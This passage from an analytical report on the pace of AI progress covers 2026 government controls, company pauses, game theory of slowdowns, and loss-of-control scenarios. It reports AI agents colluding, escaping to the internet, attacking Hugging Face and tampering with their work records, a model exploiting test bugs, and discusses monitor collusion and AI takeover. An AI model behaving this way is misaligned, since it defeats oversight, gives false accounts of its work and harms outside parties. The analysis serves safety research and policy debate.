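The restrictions ended almost as quickly. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. An ability that doubles every four months grows by only about 11% in those 18 days. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious use and work with it on future releases. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) adds that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release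 of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners.

Acting this quickly had drawbacks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) criticises the government for publishing no criteria for the shutdown and settling the matter in private, which left other companies without guidance. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) doubts that export law was meant to cover AI models. He also objects that the government singled out Anthropic, although other companies offered models with advanced cyber abilities.

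The uncertainty affected the whole industry. In The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), executives describe the improvised approach as more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and an adviser says companies were afraid to ask for clarity in case the government retaliated. Some of these people had a financial interest in fewer restrictions, but their complaint about unpredictability is convincing because a company willing to comply could not have known what would trigger an order.

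Much of this harm was avoidable. The Atlantic Council suggests requiring the government to send Congress written findings within 48 hours of an emergency order, and letting such orders expire after 30 days unless it presents new evidence. Neither rule would have delayed the action of 12 June.

The episode is also only a partial counterexample to the claim that governments respond slowly. The order restricted who could use two finished models. It didn't limit the training of new models or set a public rule for future cases.

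### How much of the lag is political?

Much of the delay in the United States is political. Congress had a draft testing bill in April, and the administration showed in June that it could restrict a model within hours. The EU's eight-month amendment also suggests that governments can act faster. If they could regularly pass and enforce AI laws in eight months, AI abilities would grow about fourfold in that time at the recent pace, which is far easier to manage than 512-fold growth.

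A lack of political will explains less of the delay in Europe. The EU wanted to regulate AI before most governments did, but it still took more than five years to go from a proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. Part of its present hesitation comes from its position in the world, which gives it reason to doubt that acting alone would achieve much. Parekh recalls President Macron's warning that if the United States and China keep all the leading AI companies, Europe may have the best regulations and nothing to regulate.

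A government that is unwilling to act also does more damage when AI improves quickly, even if it delays for the same amount of time. When a technology changes slowly, a country can usually wait two years for the next election without much harm. But if AI abilities double every four months, they grow 64-fold in those two years.

A government that has dismissed AI's risks will be unprepared if it suddenly changes its mind. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, told Politico that the administration had dismissed the risks of AI and so had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" before June. When it became alarmed, it had export controls available but few experts and no tested procedure for deciding when to use them.

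## Can AI developers slow down by themselves?

AI developers can slow down by themselves for days or weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026. A slowdown of a year or more is much harder, because a company that slows down alone falls behind rivals that don't. Some industry leaders say they want everyone to slow down, but they have not agreed on how.

### Why companies that want to slow down keep going

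Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or continue at full speed. The numbers are made up and represent how much each company values each outcome.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both developers would rather slow down together (3 each) than race (1 each). But whatever B does, A does better by continuing, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B reasons the same way, so they race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because A would gain by continuing even if A were certain that B would slow down.

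The result can change if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every three months, and each slows down only as long as the other always has. A company that breaks the deal gains one point in that round and loses two in every later round. If δ is the chance that the race goes on for another round, keeping the deal is the better choice when δ is at least 1/3. If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/3. The deal therefore holds at a δ of 0.8 even if cheating goes unnoticed for a year, but fails at a δ of 0.5 if cheating goes unnoticed for six months. So a deal is hardest to keep when companies expect the race to end soon, as they might during a fast takeoff.

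A clear lead also changes the payoffs. If A is far enough ahead, it can delay briefly and stay in first place, so slowing down alone might be worth 2 to A instead of 0. Continuing while B slows down might be worth only 2.5, because A was winning anyway. A then does better by slowing down, whatever B does. But B still prefers to continue, so A's lead shrinks until the original payoffs apply again.

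Checking on the rival helps if A can quickly see that B has restarted and then restart too. Neither company can then gain much by continuing alone, so they are choosing between both pausing, which gives them 3 each, and both continuing, which gives them 1 each.

The table assumes that the race is worth winning. If A believed that an unsafe system would be a disaster for A too, continuing alone might be worth only 2, and A would slow down as long as it expected B to do the same. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay from November 2026, says the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. If every leading company believed and acted on this, they would need reassurance that the others would slow down more than they would need penalties.

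### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Slowing down alone can be expensive for an AI developer. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that the decision to wait cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

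In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised not to release models above certain levels of ability without strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped that competitors would make similar promises and that governments would eventually turn them into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

Anthropic could rewrite its own promises, though. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 before fully defining the next safety level, although its 2023 policy required the definition first. Anthropic replied that it had changed this requirement in 2024 and that its current policy specified which abilities would trigger the next level.

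The more important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company in the payoff table would behave the same way, slowing down when it can do so without falling behind and racing otherwise. The promise therefore restrains Anthropic least when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to take shortcuts on safety.

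Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of its several-month lead by doing so.

OpenAI made an even more ambitious promise years earlier in its Charter. If another project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and would work out the details case by case. In its November essay, OpenAI instead says that developers must continue to compete while agreeing on common safety standards.

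### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main pauses and delays since August.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What prompted it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents |
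| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by Claude during tests | OpenAI paused some work after its own incident |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training got onto the internet | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Anthropic and Google continued to release models |
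| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for training; releases wait for better detection of misuse | No incident, according to Anthropic | OpenAI proposed shared standards the same day, but no pause |

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in August, but each was dealing with its own failures. There is no sign that either stopped because the other had. Axios reported OpenAI's pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted. Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

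A few weeks later, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

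Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's pause began, but OpenAI didn't announce the pause until around 25 September, so Anthropic had little chance to match it. OpenAI says it paused "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model, so it was not just reacting to an accident. But holding back a finished model does not necessarily slow development, since the company may still use it internally.

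### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company can slow down before something goes wrong. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would start initial training of its next model in January instead of November. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work was not far enough along by then.

Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run models, had already switched, and that more than 100 others were following. These moves may slow Anthropic more than the change of date, because those people are no longer making models more capable.

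Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before it presented the delay as a safety measure. The company also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

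The prospectus also makes the delay more believable, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors there. The delay was therefore probably real, but Anthropic decided on it in October or earlier and announced it at a convenient time.

The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Still, a developer that slows down alone may lose less than the zero in the payoff table implies, at least when the delay is short and customers can still buy its latest products.

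### Amodei's call for a slower pace

By the time of the delay, Amodei had been arguing for a slower industry for over two months. Employees of AI companies had also called for this in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei linked to the letter in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a similar but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage.

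In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so researchers could use extra time to study and correct such behaviour. He thinks one or two more years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

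Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators, then to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and asked governments to seek a deal with countries such as China. He did not ask anyone to stop training models altogether. Only the evaluators were something Anthropic could offer alone. Some agreements on pace would need government support, he noted, because they raise legal difficulties. (Competition law generally restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce.)

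Other companies' replies were mostly friendly. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal.

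Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced. ETV Bharat reported in September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that he also reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. His position makes commercial sense, because Meta is behind the leaders and a joint slowdown would help keep it there. But self-interest doesn't explain every developer's answer, since xAI was not leading either and Musk supported Amodei.

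Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers compete for, signed the White House accord later that month without endorsing a slower pace. In December, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants stricter rules, portrayed him as opposing meaningful federal regulation of his business.

Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". This was a serious setback for Amodei's plan, because companies may need the government's permission to make the agreements he wants. China's response was also hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

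### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. WPXI reported in December that the companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

Auditors could help companies trust each other, but the accord sets no common pace and no penalty for breaking a promise. In the payoff table, a company that signed it would still gain by continuing while the other slowed down. If auditors exposed the company, it might lose some staff and customers. That loss could matter to a company that recruits people who care about safety, but it's unlikely to outweigh the prospect of winning the race.

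OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has a similar weakness. The company wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. But the proposal does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes.

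Amodei has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Yet Anthropic privately lobbied for weaker rules than he supported in public. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden several kinds of state AI law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

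### The case against slowing down

Slowing down would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years after his death. Anyone who asks for a delay has to accept that some people who would otherwise have lived might die.

If advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them, a one-year delay would lose 2% of the total. By this rough calculation, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. If the benefits would last longer than 50 years, a smaller reduction would be enough. This doesn't settle whether to delay, because nobody knows how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk, and people who die during the delay would gain nothing from it.

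The argument about foreign rivals depends on the size of the US lead. Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. With that lead, they could take four to eight six-week delays before losing it, if Chinese companies kept their present pace. thezvi thinks the United States could slow down more than that, because he doubts that China would advance the frontier nearly as fast once it caught up. If he is right, a US slowdown would partly slow China too, since catching up is easier than leading.

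Less careful companies might also take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company can improve the whole industry by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. thezvi replies that Anthropic's success also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that a company can set an example without being in first place, although he thinks the effect is weaker.

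Both views have some evidence. Other companies copied Anthropic's scaling policy, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. But these practices set a company back much less than stopping for months would. When Anthropic's own policy threatened to set it back that much, Anthropic changed the policy. Setting an example seems to spread the less demanding safety practices, but it has so far done little to slow development.

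### Do the pauses control the pace?

So far, AI developers have mostly paused to fix things after something went wrong. Three of the five pauses in the table followed incidents, and a fourth followed poor test results. In each case the company was fixing a particular weakness, and OpenAI restarted training as soon as it judged its fixes sufficient.

These slowdowns have also been much shorter than the one or two years Amodei wants. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, and Anthropic's six-week delay is between 6% and 12% of the time he wants. A single company could hardly slow down for that long, because leading US developers are usually only a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead.

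The delay also did not cancel the recent acceleration. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, a year with six weeks of no progress would still bring about 1.8 times as much improvement as a year at the old pace. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan.

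Anthropic's new waiting period comes closer to control because it doesn't depend on an accident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. The rule acts directly on the feedback loop that speeds up AI research. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and the rule exempts safety work, which Anthropic itself defines.

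January will be a harder test of Anthropic's restraint than November was. If its safety work is unfinished by then, the company will have to either extend the delay and lose more of its lead or start training anyway.

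## What harm could this kind of takeoff do?

In a moderate, uncontrolled takeoff, people could gradually lose the power to make decisions, and new dangers could arise faster than anyone builds defences against them. In the worst case, people would permanently lose control of their future. Nobody knows how likely that is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that some experts find a loss of control within several years implausible and others find it likely. Its definition of loss of control includes both people passively giving up control and AI systems actively undermining it.

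Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes one scenario of each kind. The survey's draft definitions cite the essay as a model for the uncontrolled takeoff.

### Steering by what people can measure

In the first story, Christiano expects AI to improve faster at persuading people than at helping them make decisions, because machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful. A computer can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Trial and error can't teach it how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because nobody can quickly score the answer.

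Companies, police forces and governments already rely on rough measures of what people want, such as profit, recorded crime and approval ratings. At first, AI that pursues these measures also gives people much of what they want. Later, manipulation becomes the easiest way to improve the measures, so companies deceive their customers and police forces suppress complaints. People notice, and for a while they choose better measures or ban the worst tricks. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to repair, so they leave the repairs to AI, which again pursues something measurable. By then, millions of AI systems are in effect working against any large reform.

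A measure can work for years and then fail. Suppose, for example, that an hour of police work can either prevent two crimes or discourage victims from reporting one. A force that wants to lower recorded crime will prevent crimes. If AI makes prevention one and a half times as effective and discouragement four times as effective, the same hour can prevent three crimes or keep four from being reported. The force can now lower recorded crime more by discouraging reports, even though this lets actual crime rise.

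People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while. A country that slows its AI development also falls behind its rivals.

This scenario depends on AI remaining much better at hitting targets than at helping people understand their situation, and on anyone who holds back losing out to competitors. It would therefore stop if AI could reliably explain the effects of a policy, or if an agreement let countries slow down together. Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably argue about whether AI's influence was any worse.

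Mild versions of the early stages already exist. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests, and programmers with AI tools wrote far more code without releasing much more software. People spotted both problems fairly easily, whereas the later stages depend on problems that people can't spot or correct.

### Systems that seek influence

In Christiano's second story, some AI systems try to gain influence for themselves. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to score well because developers give more responsibility to systems that perform. Developers therefore can't use the scores to distinguish it from a system that simply does its job.

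Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals. But developers change models gradually, so a model may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to scheme.

AI systems that seek influence could be hard to remove. If developers give larger roles to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. Overseers need to understand more than the systems they watch, so once AI can outthink people, the overseers must be AI systems too, and they may also seek influence.

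For years these systems would mostly be useful, apart from occasional failures such as an automated company that steals money. The disaster would come during a war, a cyberattack or some other shock, when a few automated systems fail and the disruption makes others fail. Systems that had behaved well only because it brought them influence would then gain more by taking control. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure". He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and their automated forces ignore it.

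Whether systems fail together matters more than how often they fail on average. Suppose a country relies on 1,000 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month. If they fail independently, about ten fail every month and the country copes. If they all share one hidden flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing each month, in most months none fail, but there is an 11% chance each year that all of them fail at once.

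This scenario happens only if influence-seeking behavior survives training and escapes detection, and society depends on AI too heavily to recover. Reliable tests for hidden aims would stop it. Running essential services on different models would also help, as would keeping ways to run them without AI, though Christiano expects the latter to be very expensive.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that current models secretly pursue goals unrelated to their tasks. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he observes that when models fail at a task, the failure is still related to it. For example, a model may follow an instruction too literally or break rules to finish the task. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment". If he is right, developers can use one model to monitor another, because the two have no shared goal to collude on. He accepts that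 more capable models might start to scheme.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers some small-scale evidence. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents instead coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. According to METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the board held over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

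The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

This partly resembles Christiano's second story, because hundreds of agents misbehaved together, the barriers between them failed, and they tried to hide what they had done. But METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. That is closer to his first story, in which AI systems pursue a score by means nobody intended, and it fits Barak's description of bounded misalignment.

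The agents' cooperation is a bigger problem for Barak's argument about monitors. His argument could still be right, because these agents all had similar tasks, while a monitor would have different instructions. But anyone who relies on AI monitors should now test whether the monitors would cooperate with the agents they watch.

The attack does not prove that the agents sought lasting power or could have kept it. It also provides no evidence about the last step in Christiano's story, because society did not depend on these agents.

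### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power, even if each replacement makes sense. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others, since people with less income usually have less political influence.

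In government, for example, a leader who wants to persecute opponents currently needs many officials to cooperate. Barak imagines AI tax inspectors that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after the government's critics. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could let a leader seize power with less human support.

If people hand the world's work to AI, they could find it difficult to take back. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that this would be like delegating the work to 100 billion employees. People would have no one else to do it, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the decision.

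Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count heavy reliance on AI as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. As long as people can overrule AI systems, replace them and reform the institutions that use them, they may still be able to recover that influence. Barak expects democracy to provide a way to do so, because voters would force their government to respond to widespread economic pain. That protection lasts only while governments depend on voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to weaken.

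Employment is a good place to look for early signs of harm, since most people get their income and much of their bargaining power from work. The evidence is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did not find widespread job losses, but they did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

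AI may be replacing beginners first, because their tasks are often simple and well defined. But firms also cut back on hiring beginners for other reasons, such as high interest rates, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much AI is responsible. The lack of wider job losses isn't very reassuring, because only about a fifth of US firms were using AI in July 2026.

### Threats that speed up more than defences

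Fast progress can do harm even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally with the tasks it can do. For example, Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that designing a dangerous virus takes 20 months. Designing a vaccine takes ten months, and producing and administering it takes another 12, so the defence takes 22 months in total, about as long as designing the virus. If AI makes all design work ten times faster but production and administration still take 12 months, the virus takes two months and the defence takes 13. An attacker could then design six viruses in the time defenders need to protect people against one.

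The example leaves out obstacles that slow attackers down. Barak points out that attackers need materials and equipment and have to avoid detection, which helps explain why biological attacks are so rare. Governments can also prepare defences that work against many diseases, such as early detection, protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Barak is unsure whether AI will favour attack or defence in biology. He sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to gain time to build these defences.

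The order of events matters too. If models that can help design viruses arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse, the gap will be wider.

Cybersecurity is different because both sides work mostly with software. Barak expects AI to help defenders more in the long run. It makes fixing bugs cheaper, and it could do the work of the round-the-clock security staff that a small hospital can't afford today. But attackers may adopt AI sooner, and Chan and colleagues note that defenders still have to get changes through slow human organisations. A rapid takeoff could therefore bring a dangerous period even if AI eventually favours defenders.

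### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate a speed-up in technology in general by imagining the scientific and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic test would have taken place about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

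Faster technological change would be harder to manage because people would still think, negotiate and sleep at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions would have the same problem. The EU AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models. At ten times the normal pace, a law that took as long would be enforced only after more than 50 years' worth of technological change.

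Governments could then face several hard-to-reverse decisions in a short time. They might have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction, decide whether digital beings have rights, and settle who owns resources in space. Better AI advisers could help with some of these choices, but some problems may arise before trustworthy advisers exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration starts.

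They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year, because models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Allowing for diminishing returns, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

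That leaves a large margin, but only if extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Where it can't, even a thousand times more research effort than required would achieve little. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress matters, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could compensate for slow ones in medicine or particle physics. This may preserve the claim about a century of progress, but it weakens the argument about crowded decisions, because a century's progress in mathematics would leave governments with fewer urgent choices than a century's progress in weapons.

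### Many dangers at once

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that if AI leads to catastrophe, the cause will probably be a combination of such pressures. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he imagines AI taking six months to three years to go from transforming the economy to superintelligence. At least three companies are within six months of one another. Everyone knows the stakes are enormous, and people under time pressure make reasonable decisions that together make the situation worse.

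During those months, war, terrorism, a power grab by a company or country, and a takeover by AI all become serious possibilities. If five such dangers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23%. In Hobbhahn's story, the dangers also make one another more likely, since a country that fears its rival's AI has more reason to skip safety tests.

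Barak, like Hobbhahn, guesses that a bad outcome would most likely have many causes, and he calls this the "hot mess" scenario. Their agreement isn't strong evidence, because a category that includes every combination of causes will seem more likely than any single story. This view also gives governments little guidance about what to do first, which Hobbhahn finds unsatisfying.

Some of his assumptions have held up well. The leading companies are close together, and the United States still has no general law on the safety of advanced AI. But he thought it extremely unlikely that any company would voluntarily pause, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did, though only for weeks.

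### Could one company or country pull far ahead?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain enough of a lead to take over the world, even if gradual progress gives rivals time to catch up. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, had weapons that no army of 1910 could have matched. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years might give the same advantage as those 30 years.

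Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had assumed that a company's lead, measured in years, could stay the same while everyone sped up. But a company with 100 secret ideas is one year ahead if its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, and only about five weeks ahead if they discover 1,000 a year. Leads therefore shrink as progress accelerates, when most progress comes from ideas that everyone can use.

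He still thinks that shorter leads become more valuable during a takeoff, and that a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. It might take over a government through lobbying and other influence, without fighting a war. Christiano agrees that a major country could pull ahead, but doubts that a company could.

Rapid diffusion is the main reason to expect a balance. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility and cite research that puts open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. That lead is modest at today's pace, but if AI progressed ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, the lead would equal more than three years of current progress.

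Whether the delay stays the same depends on where the progress comes from. If companies keep learning from published research and from one another's staff, followers should speed up along with the leader. If a company's own AI systems make most of its discoveries and it keeps them secret, Kokotajlo's original argument becomes stronger again. Rivals who expect such a lead might also threaten or attack the leader before it becomes unbeatable.

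### Compared with an abrupt takeoff

Respondents to the 2022 survey expected an abrupt takeoff to have much more impact than a moderate uncontrolled one. Some of the harms would also take a different form.

| Harm | Takeoff over months or years | Takeoff over days or weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by poor measures | Can spread through companies and governments | Has little time to spread |
| AI systems seeking influence | Could involve many organisations | Could start and finish inside one AI company |
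| Threats outpacing defences | Some defences arrive in time | Almost no new defences arrive in time |
| One actor gaining a decisive lead | Rivals have time to copy advances | Rivals may have no time to respond |

Christiano's stories assume that AI has spread widely, which is less likely in a faster takeoff. A gradual takeoff gives society more time to become dependent on AI, but it also lets people correct some of their mistakes before AI becomes too powerful.

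Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why early mistakes by AI systems are useful. Weaker systems are worse at judging when they will be caught, and they are easier to stop. If they lie or break out of a test, researchers learn about the problem while there is still time to work on it. In an abrupt takeoff, the first clear warning might come only days before someone builds a system that nobody can stop.

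Carlsmith doesn't expect warnings to be enough. Recognising a problem is easier than solving it, and a quick fix may only hide it. Punishing a model for lying, for example, may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. Warnings may become rarer as models get better at predicting what people will notice, which could look like progress on safety. Some developers may continue anyway because they consider the risk small or the rewards worth it. Christiano adds that if people deal well with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to do more.

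OpenAI recognised its problem after July and strengthened its controls, but another of its models still got onto the internet in September.

Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and emissions were still a growing problem when Carlsmith wrote in 2021. He notes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which might make governments act sooner, but they would also have far less time.

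## What could bring the pace under control?

Controlling the pace of AI would require a way for outsiders to see how fast the research is going, government rules that take effect without a new law, and limits that rival countries can verify. Outsiders have begun to get access to AI companies, but the rules and limits are still mostly proposals. Other proposals are meant to prepare society for the pace rather than control it.

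Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They want governments to prepare measures early and activate them as evidence comes in.

### Reports and embedded evaluators

Chan and colleagues suggest making AI companies report on their automated research to governments and outside auditors. Some figures, such as how a company divides its research spending, would help estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is. Others, such as AI's share of research contributions, would show whether one has begun. Companies would also explain how they decide to give AI a larger role in research, how they supervise it and what has gone wrong.

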